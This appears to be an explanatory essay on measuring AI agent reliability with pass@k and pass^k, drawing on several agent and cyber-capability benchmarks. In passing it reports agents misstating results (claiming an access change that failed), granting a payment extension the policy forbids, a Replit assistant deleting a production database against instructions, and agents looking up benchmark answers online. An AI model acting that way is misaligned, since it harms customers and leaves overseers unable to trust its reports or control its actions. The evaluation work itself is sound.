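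Making attempts cheaper doesn't solve the problem of selecting a correct one. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reduces the text that a coding agent has to reprocess at each step, so that three attempts cost 1.9 times as much as one ordinary attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The paper still identifies selection as a bottleneck when an agent makes several attempts in parallel.

### When more attempts make the result worse

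A common way to use repeated attempts is to retry until one passes a checker, then accept it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that an imperfect checker limits how good the result can get. Extra attempts raise the chance that the checker will accept something, but not the chance that an accepted attempt on a given task is correct.

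The last column of the first table gives this limit for a checker that accepts 2% of wrong attempts. With p = 0.01 and unlimited attempts, the checker will eventually accept one, but that attempt will be correct only 34% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval's short Python problems. They used the benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to check whether accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more false successes. Even with unlimited attempts, several of them couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

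The limit becomes more serious when a false success causes harm, such as a bug that reaches customers. The paper's theoretical model divides tasks into easy and hard ones. With values based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the results when the user takes the first accepted program, with a correct program worth 1 and finding nothing worth 0.

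| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | Nothing accepted | Average value if a wrong program costs 1 | Average value if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Pass@k computed from the checker's verdicts approaches 100% as k grows, but the user gets a correct program at most 71.6% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. The best limit is two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much harm. If it does more than about five times as much, the user is better off not trying at all.

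Further attempts do harm because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Two rejections raise the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 97%. On a hard task, the next attempt has a 13% chance of being correct and a 22% chance of being wrong but accepted.

Real samples gave a similar result. When the penalty for a false success was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. For some models, the share of false successes rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile if the penalty was small.

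These experiments used short functions and one kind of checker, so the best number of attempts for a long agent task could be quite different. The limit also applies only to a user who takes the first accepted attempt. A selector that collects several accepted attempts and compares them, or writes new tests as CodeMonkeys does, may do better because it has more information.

### Tasks with exact checks

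Some tasks largely avoid both problems. If a mathematician states a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, an agent can make a thousand attempts and the checker can pick out a valid one. Stroebl and colleagues call such a checker an oracle verifier because it has no false successes. If it rejects a good proof, perhaps because it ran out of time, the agent can usually try again. Pass@k is then close to the mathematician's chance of getting a valid proof, as long as she can afford k attempts.

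A check is exact only if incorrect results can't pass it, and having a program perform the check doesn't guarantee that. The τ²-bench grader compares databases in a completely repeatable way, but on 23 tasks it gives full marks to an agent that does nothing.

Proof checkers also don't check whether the statement being proved is the one somebody wanted to prove. This matters most for software, where a person has to write down formally what the program should do. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building formally verified software, warns that even carefully reviewed specifications can contradict one another or be impossible to satisfy. An agent would fail such a task however many attempts it made. *Vero* therefore lets agents submit a machine-checked proof that the specification is faulty, so the benchmark's designers can correct it instead of counting the failure against the agent.

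## Why a high pass@k can go with low reliability

Pass@k gives an agent full credit for a task it solves at least once in k attempts, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Two agents with the same pass@k can therefore differ greatly in reliability. Thinkingbox-Bench provides the clearest evidence of this, because Li and colleagues ran 18 language models 20 times on each of the same 507 business tasks.

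### The Thinkingbox tasks

The tasks are set in five fictional companies: a retailer, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of an online bank and a consulting firm. A customer might want a refund for a late parcel, or an employee might need access to a program. Li and colleagues modelled the workflows on confidential business cases but invented all the people and records. They don't claim that the mix of tasks is typical of office work.

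The agent must follow the company's written policy and has between 27 and 38 tools for reading and changing records. As in τ-bench, the grader compares the final database with the one result the task's designers approved. The agent can reach that result by any route, but the attempt fails if the final database differs in any way, including by an extra change.

On 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message, for instance for whether the agent revealed confidential information about a hotel. On the other 477, the grader doesn't check what the agent told the customer, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. The scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

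### Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra

The table shows four of the models. Its last three columns count tasks.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20 | Never solved | Solved 1 to 19 times | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
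| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra are less than one percentage point apart at pass@1, well within the margin of error. But Kimi-K3 solved 116 more tasks at least once than GPT-6 Astra did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 163 more tasks every time. Which model someone would pick depends on the metric, since Kimi-K3 leads by 23 points on pass@20 and GPT-6 Astra leads by 29 on pass^20.

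Kimi-K3 is closer to the imaginary agent Even, which has the same chance of success on every task, and GPT-6 Astra is closer to Split, which always succeeds or always fails on any given task. Both models succeeded in roughly half of their attempts on the tasks they solved only some of the time, but Kimi-K3 had three times as many of these tasks.

Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, beat Claude Opus 5 by ten points at pass@20, although Claude Opus 5 solved six times as many tasks in all 20 attempts (pass^20). A high pass@20 doesn't always come with a low pass^20. GPT-5.4 had a pass@20 of 91.1% and the third-highest pass^20 of the 18 models, at 30.6%.

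GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks in all twenty attempts, but Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of them, so broken tasks can't explain most of these failures. GPT-6 Astra may have misread some policies the same way each time. Li and colleagues don't test this, but a consistent misreading would cause it to fail every attempt, because the grader accepts only one final state.

Li and colleagues also ran eight of the models on HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval programming problems with more tests. On HumanEval+, GPT-5.6-sol had a pass@1 of 93.3% and solved 92.7% of the problems in all five attempts. On the business tasks, its pass@1 was 61.9%, and it solved only 16% of the tasks in all twenty attempts. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because twenty successes in a row are harder to get than five. Still, the model's near-perfect consistency on short programs didn't carry over to tasks involving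 customers and databases.

### What the reported pass^20 includes

With twenty attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved all twenty times. Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate, which is too high on average. For GPT-5.2, the plug-in estimate is 11.75%, but the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) every time.

They chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure, making it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. But the plug-in estimate hardly helps with those, because nearly all of the extra credit goes to tasks that the model almost always solves. A task solved in ten of twenty attempts adds about a millionth of a task to the total, while one solved in nineteen adds 0.36.

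This doesn't affect the main comparison. GPT-6 Astra solved 45.6% of the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 solved 13.4%, so the gap is slightly wider than in the reported scores. Claude Opus 5's reported 47.53% equals 241/507, which suggests that its row doesn't use the plug-in estimate. In a like-for-like comparison, it leads GPT-6 Astra by about two points instead of 0.6.

### How one change can move the scores apart

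On a single task, pass@k and pass^k both rise when the per-attempt success rate p rises. They can move in opposite directions only when averaged over a set of tasks, if a change to the agent raises p on some tasks and lowers it on others.

Suppose an airline tests its agent on ten tasks. Five are ordinary requests, and the agent always gets them right. The other five require an exception to the usual rules, which the agent never finds. The developer adds an instruction to look for exceptions. The agent now finds the right exception in one attempt out of five, but in one out of ten attempts at an ordinary request, it grants an exception that doesn't apply.

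| Agent | p on ordinary requests | p on exceptions | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the change | 0.9 | 0.2 | 55% | 83.6% | 29.5% |

Pass@5 is most sensitive to changes in p on tasks where p is low, and pass^5 on tasks where p is high. Raising a task's p from 0 to 0.2 increases the chance of at least one success in five attempts from 0 to 67%, but the chance of five successes in a row stays close to 0. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 leaves the chance of at least one success at almost 100%, but cuts the chance of five in a row from 100% to 59%.

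Before the change, the airline could leave five kinds of request to the agent without checking, and now it can't leave any. Pass@1 and pass@5 both went up, so a developer who looked only at those two metrics would see a clear improvement.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Astra on Thinkingbox-Bench lowers pass@1 from 65.4% to 58.3% and pass@20 from 91.1% to 71.0%, but raises the number of tasks solved every time from 128 to 231. A company that checks each result and can safely retry would do better with GPT-5.4, while one that wants to hand over particular tasks completely might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

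### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Trying again is safe only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 43%, the final database contained something that shouldn't have been there, such as a duplicate record or a change to the wrong one.

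In one example, an insurance customer is seven days late with a $210 payment and asks for more time. The agent confirms her identity and looks up her history, which shows two payment arrangements in the past year, the most the policy allows her. The agent should refuse, but it grants a third arrangement, closes the ticket and tells her the new due date, and every tool call works.

As with a wrongly changed booking, a second attempt would be a different task, because the agent would have to recognise the mistake and withdraw the extension. Probably no one would ask for a second attempt either, because the customer got what she wanted and the agent closed the ticket as solved.

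Other failures are easier to recover from. For example, a bank employee asks for more access to a program, and the tool returns an error, but the agent tells him that it has updated his access. He will discover the mistake as soon as he tries to use the program, and a second attempt can start from the same records.

If an agent refunds the wrong order and a retry then refunds the correct one, the company has paid twice and still has to recover the first payment. Some actions can't be undone at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit AI assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

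Retries can increase the total damage even while they help more customers. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests with p = 0.7, and 43% of its failed attempts leave an unwanted change. With one attempt each, 700 customers get the right result, and the agent leaves about 130 unwanted changes. If somebody spots every failure and allows up to three attempts, 973 customers get the right result, but failed attempts rise from 300 to 417 and unwanted changes rise to about 180. Pass@3 would be 97.3%, because it doesn't count unwanted changes. These figures optimistically assume that earlier failures don't make later attempts harder.

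### The 97% and 34% figures

The often repeated figures of 97% for an agent's pass@3 and 34% for its pass^3 also come from an assumed success rate of 0.7. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) introduces them with the words "empirical testing reveals" and cites a guide from a web agency.

That guide, Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), displays "97% vs ~34% for the same agent" near the top. Further down, it explains that it calculated these figures for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, and it quotes Philipp Schmid's blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), which calculates both scores for a hypothetical flight-booking agent with a 70% success rate.

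The 97.3% and 34.3% figures are calculated from p = 0.7, as they were for the booking agent. Nobody in this chain of sources ran an agent to get either number.

Like Even, the imagined agent has the same p on every task, which gives the highest pass@3 (97.3%) and the lowest pass^3 (34.3%) possible for a pass@1 of 70%. A real agent with the same pass@1 succeeds more often on some tasks than on others, so its pass@3 is lower and its pass^3 is higher.

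### Agents that carry on when they should stop

*DMAIC-Bench* measures both scores on a different kind of work, in which an agent analyses factory data step by step. It is named after Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control, the five stages of a method for improving industrial processes. Some steps are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, engineers can calculate whether a process can meet its specifications only if the process is stable. If a chart shows that it isn't, the agent has to do something else, such as look for the cause of the instability.

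Thirteen agents each attempted 97 tasks three times. Their pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, and their pass^3 ranged from 10% to 29%. On the 18 tasks that call for a different route after a failed check, 11 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best agent solved only two of the tasks all three times.

The paper's data suggest that agents rarely made a correct change of route at all, whereas the paper concludes that they rarely reproduce one across attempts. The 13 agents made 234 first attempts at these tasks, and only six followed the correct route to the end. In 216 of the attempts, the agent calculated whether the process could meet its specifications even though the data had already shown that the process was unstable. Pass^3 can't distinguish consistent failure from inconsistency, because a task adds nothing to the score whether the agent solves it twice in three attempts or never. The zeros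 here come mainly from consistent failure, unlike Kimi-K3's low pass^20, which comes mainly from tasks that it solved some of the time.

The grading also fails an attempt as soon as the agent runs a forbidden calculation, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts read the reports from 32 wrong decisions to continue or take an invalid route. They found that 17 reports contained a forbidden conclusion or a recommendation based on one, while the other 15 left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. A customer who reads only the report would therefore be misled less often than the scores suggest.

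In another experiment, the agents' instructions stated that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task. GPT-6 Astra then made the right choice at 79% of the points where it should have stopped or changed route, up from 23%. But where it should have carried on, its accuracy fell from 82% to 67%. The airline example had the same trade-off, since one instruction helped with exceptions but hurt ordinary requests.

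### What pass^k leaves out

Pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task, but most customers bring different tasks. Suppose 1,000 customers each bring a request drawn at random from the Thinkingbox tasks, and the agent gets one attempt at each. Kimi-K3 would fail about 426 requests and GPT-6 Astra about 417. The chance that three customers in a row get the right result is 19% for Kimi-K3 and 20% for GPT-6 Astra. These results are close despite the 29-point gap in pass^20 because the number of failures depends only on pass@1.

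*Pass@k vs Pass^k* describes pass^3 as the chance of handling three consecutive requests, which is correct only if the requests are equally hard for the agent. For a random mix of requests, the chance of handling all three is pass@1 cubed.

The difference between Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra matters when a company can tell which tasks each agent solves reliably. The company could give GPT-6 Astra the 231 tasks it solved every time and send the rest to staff, but it could give Kimi-K3 only 68. Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that developers can build safeguards around an agent that always fails on the same tasks, but not around one that fails on different tasks from run to run. Dividing the work this way requires new requests to resemble the tested ones closely enough for someone to sort them.

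Real requests vary more than repeated attempts at the same task. Every attempt at a Thinkingbox task begins with the same message and the same records, and the simulated customer is always cooperative and never changes her mind. An agent might succeed twenty times with "Friday morning" and fail when a customer writes "Friday AM".

Rabanser and colleagues test this kind of variation separately. They ran 15 models on GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. Besides repeating each task five times, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed the format of the data. Most models handled failing tools and new formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. This is surprising because rewording looks like the smallest of these changes.

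Pass^k also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other occasionally deletes documents permanently. If the two agents have the same success rate on every task, their pass^k scores are the same.

To capture the difference, the researchers multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, each scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because a rare disaster would almost disappear in an average. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. A language model judged the violations, so the exact counts are uncertain.

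Pass^k can also be higher for an agent that solves little beyond the easy tasks. Suppose one agent always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the others, while another solves every task with probability 0.9 on each independent attempt. The first agent has the higher pass^k once k reaches 9, because its score stays at 0.4 while the second agent's falls to about 0.39.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass^8 | Pass^20 |
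|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves four tasks out of ten | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Solves every task with p = 0.9 | 90% | 43% | 12% |

The agent that can do only four of the tasks scores more than three times as high on pass^20, although the other agent would help more than twice as many customers. Reports should therefore give pass@1 alongside pass^k.

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that separates consistency from success. For each task, they double the observed success rate, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. This measure also has to be read alongside pass@1, because an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score. With only five attempts per task, the score is slightly too high. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because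 five attempts can't split evenly.

### Will better agents be reliable anyway?

An agent with a near-perfect pass@1 must also be reliable, because pass^20 can't be lower than pass@1 raised to the twentieth power. If pass@1 is 99%, pass^20 is at least 82%. But GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 is 58%, so its pass^20 could be anything from almost zero to 58%, and its reliability has to be measured separately. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) also treats success on a single attempt and consistent success over many as separate properties, and finds that the two diverge on longer tasks.

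Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over the 24 months to mid-2026. Accuracy rose a great deal, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

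The results from Thinkingbox-Bench, which includes newer models, are somewhat more encouraging. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks every time and GPT-6 Astra solved 231, while no other model solved more than 128. But GPT-5.6-sol solved only 82, fewer than the earlier GPT-5.4, so a newer release isn't always more consistent.

How much consistency an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. A programmer who reads every suggestion before using it may find it very useful. An airline that lets the agent issue refunds unsupervised would have to find and correct one mistake for every ten customers.

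## Choosing k and reporting the result

The right score for an agent depends on how many attempts the user can make, who checks them and how serious a failure would be. As a rule, k should be the number of attempts someone will actually make.

### A customer who gets one try

For a customer-service agent, pass@1 predicts how many requests will go wrong. Pass^k helps the company decide which kinds of requests the agent can handle alone, and Anthropic recommends it for customer-facing agents.

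In principle, the k in pass^k is the number of times a request will come in before someone reviews the agent's work. That could be hundreds, which is more attempts than most evaluators can run. Evaluators can more easily set a minimum success rate for each kind of request and work out how many successes in a row would be good evidence of it. An agent with a success rate of p = 0.9 has less than a 5% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row. For p = 0.95 the number is 59, and for p = 0.99 it is 299. An airline that wants evidence of a 95% success rate on one kind of refund therefore needs 59 successes in a row.

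Anthropic also suggests keeping the tasks an agent already handles as a regression suite, which developers rerun to check that nothing has got worse. The pass rate should be close to 100%, but a single failure is weak evidence of a problem. If a suite has 50 tasks and the agent solves each with p = 0.99, at least one task will fail in 39% of runs. The developer should rerun the failed task several times before blaming the latest change.

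### A patch that someone tests

For a coding agent whose patches go through tests, k is the number of attempts the developer will pay for, and the relevant score is the success rate after selection. In the CodeMonkeys experiment, making ten attempts and selecting one gained 11.6 points over a single attempt. If a correct fix is worth $100, that gain is worth $11.60 per task, so the nine extra attempts and the selection must cost less than that. A developer who used pass@10 instead would see a 24-point gain and be willing to pay up to $24.

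Agents compared at the same k can also differ in cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 30% on a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, while o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Two attempts by o4-mini would cost about two fifths as much as one by GPT-5, and its pass@2 must lie between 27% and 47%. With a good way to choose between the two results, o4-mini could easily be better value.

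### Training signal and hidden ability

For someone planning to train an agent with GRPO, pass@k minus pass^k estimates the share of tasks the agent can learn from. It is the chance that a group of k attempts at a task includes both successes and failures, and GRPO learns only from such mixed groups. With groups of five, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym would give mixed results on about 37% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Devstral-2 in nano-agent on 27%.

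Searching for abilities that an agent rarely shows requires a large k, and therefore a large n. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. This is sensible for office work or ordinary programming, but less so for research mathematics, where a problem may be too hard. A reference solution that passes the grader shows that a task is possible.

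### When one success is enough to matter

An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability may care whether a model succeeds even once. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test. The institute had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network without human help. It disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them.

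*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every run.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate to 92%, which hardly matters to anyone worried about misuse. The institute disclosed the fault, so readers can make the adjustment themselves. A setup error matters more because it gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so the success rates are for an easier task than planned. The network also had no security team watching it.

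GPT-5.6 Sol's failures need to be interpreted as carefully as the successes of the other two. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even under identical conditions, twelve failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 22%.

An attacker's k depends on their budget. At $168 per attempt, $10,000 pays for 59 attempts. A model with p = 0.02 would succeed at least once in 59 independent attempts about 70% of the time, but an evaluator who made only 12 attempts would see no successes 78% of the time. On a defended network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders. If they notice each failure with probability d and then shut the attacker out, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited money, is p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p = 0.02 and d = 0.2, that is about 9%.

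The budget for each attempt also matters. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far above the usual limit. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The institute concludes that tests with small budgets can miss dangerous abilities, and asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending.

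It illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. But 25 short attempts use no more tokens than one long attempt. Their pass@25 would be 72% if p were 0.05 on every task, but 5% if the model always solved the same 5% of tasks. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should therefore try both long attempts and many attempts.

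The same post recommends cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On hard tasks, cost per success is high when the token limit is too low for the agent to finish. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can use the lowest point to choose a limit. For a dangerous ability, though, an attacker may be willing to pay far more per success than this minimum.

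Results can also change without a new model name. The AI Security Institute found that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview solved one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. The checkpoint it had tested earlier never completed the second network. A report should therefore identify the exact version. Counts such as "3 of 10" are better than "30%" because they show how little data there is. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 of 10 is 11% to 60%.

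Evaluators who need only one success can save money by stopping as soon as they get it, but c/n will then be too high on average. For an agent with p = 0.5, it averages 0.69. If the agent first succeeds on the third attempt, the report should say that rather than give a success rate of 33%. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running attempts where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a more sensible way to save attempts, but the report should still state any stopping rule that depends on the results.

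### Misleading headlines

An evaluator who chooses k after seeing the results can often choose the winner. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, agent A has a 0.9 chance per attempt of solving each of six, agent B has a 0.2 chance per attempt of solving each of eight, and neither ever solves the rest. A leads at pass@5 by 60% to 54%, but B leads at pass@10 by 71% to 60%. Both results are correct. Even when two agents are equally good, trying several values of k makes it more likely that one of them shows a lead by chance. The evaluator should choose k before seeing the results and publish the rest of the pass@k curve too.

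Setting one agent's pass@k beside another's pass@1 is worse, because the comparison has no correct reading. Bjarnason and colleagues ran both of these agents in R2E-Gym:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, temperature 1.0 | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, temperature 0 | 35.4% | 60.3% |

A chart labelled "success rate" could show DeepSWE-preview at 52.9% and Devstral-2 at 35.4%, which would put DeepSWE-preview 17.5 points ahead even though it is behind on both scores.

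An agent's reported cost and speed can mislead in the same way. Constantin's headline about the simulated network gives a time of five hours, and the article gives a cost of $50, but both figures come from the fastest of twelve runs. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

### What current reports disclose

Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely state how many runs were used to compute a pass@1 score. Some recent reports do state it. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials with default sampling and the highest reasoning effort, unless the card notes otherwise. Such an average is a pass@1 with n = 5, not a pass@5.

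The effort setting is worth disclosing, because on one coding benchmark the score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at the highest. Anthropic took competitors' scores from their own reports instead of running those models, so differences in harness or effort may explain part of any gap in scores.

A score reported under one model's name can also include attempts that another model finished. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but when a safety filter is triggered in Fable 5, an older model takes over the rest of the attempt. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and attributes the difference to these handovers. Dropping the affected attempts would probably narrow the gap, but it would also overstate the performance that Fable 5 users get.

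Error bars make small gaps easier to judge. For a benchmark of scientific work in a terminal, Vellum, a software company, reproduces Anthropic's scores with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Fable 5's 2.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol (24.7% to 22.4%) could easily be noise, but Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 (52.6% to 24.7%) is far too large for that. On the public leaderboard, which uses three trials per task and its own choice of harness, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.0%, well within one standard error of the 29.0% from Anthropic's set-up.

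Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, give the best level reached in three trials, an average over all the trials, and the money spent. Readers can see both what a model managed once and what it usually does.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard discloses the most about how its evaluation was run and what it cost. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and they publish the harness, the cost in dollars and tokens, and the full logs. From the logs, they found that one harness for the airline tasks had leaked benchmark data to the agent, and they excluded its results. They also found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online. No score would have revealed either problem, whatever its k. They also report that some services offered compressed versions of a model under the same name, which is another reason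 to record the provider and date of each run.

### What to report

The table below lists what a reader needs to check a result or compare it with another. The last column gives an example for an imaginary airline agent, and **all its numbers are invented**.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model version, harness, provider, effort, dates | Model X, version 3; harness 1.4; own servers; medium effort; 2–4 March |
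| n | Tasks, and attempts per task | 100 tasks, 10 attempts each |
| k | Values, and when chosen | 1 and 5, chosen before the first run |
| Estimator | Formula for each score | Unbiased formulas, averaged over tasks |
| Temperature | Agent and simulated user | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Turn budget | Limit, and whether the agent knows it | 30 turns, stated in the instructions |
| Resets | What each attempt starts with | New database copy, conversation and workspace; no saved memory |
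| Grader | Method, known errors, any selection | Final database check; rejected an agent that did nothing on all 100 tasks; all 10 successes on rarely solved tasks were genuine; no selection |
| Excluded attempts | Number, reason, treatment | 6 replaced because the database never started; 14 that reached the turn limit counted as failures |
| Scores and error bars | 95% margins, and what they cover | Pass@1 69.5% ± 7.2; pass@5 85.0% ± 6.5; pass^5 48.4% ± 8.8; for similar new tasks |
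| Cost | Per attempt and per success | $0.40 and $0.58 |

The report should also give the number of tasks at each success count, from which a reader can recompute every score up to k = 10:

| Successes in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (invented) | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 40 |

The imaginary airline might want to let its agent handle the 40 tasks it solved every time. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 74%, so the airline should test those tasks further. Reaching 59 attempts on each would take another 1,960 attempts and cost $784.
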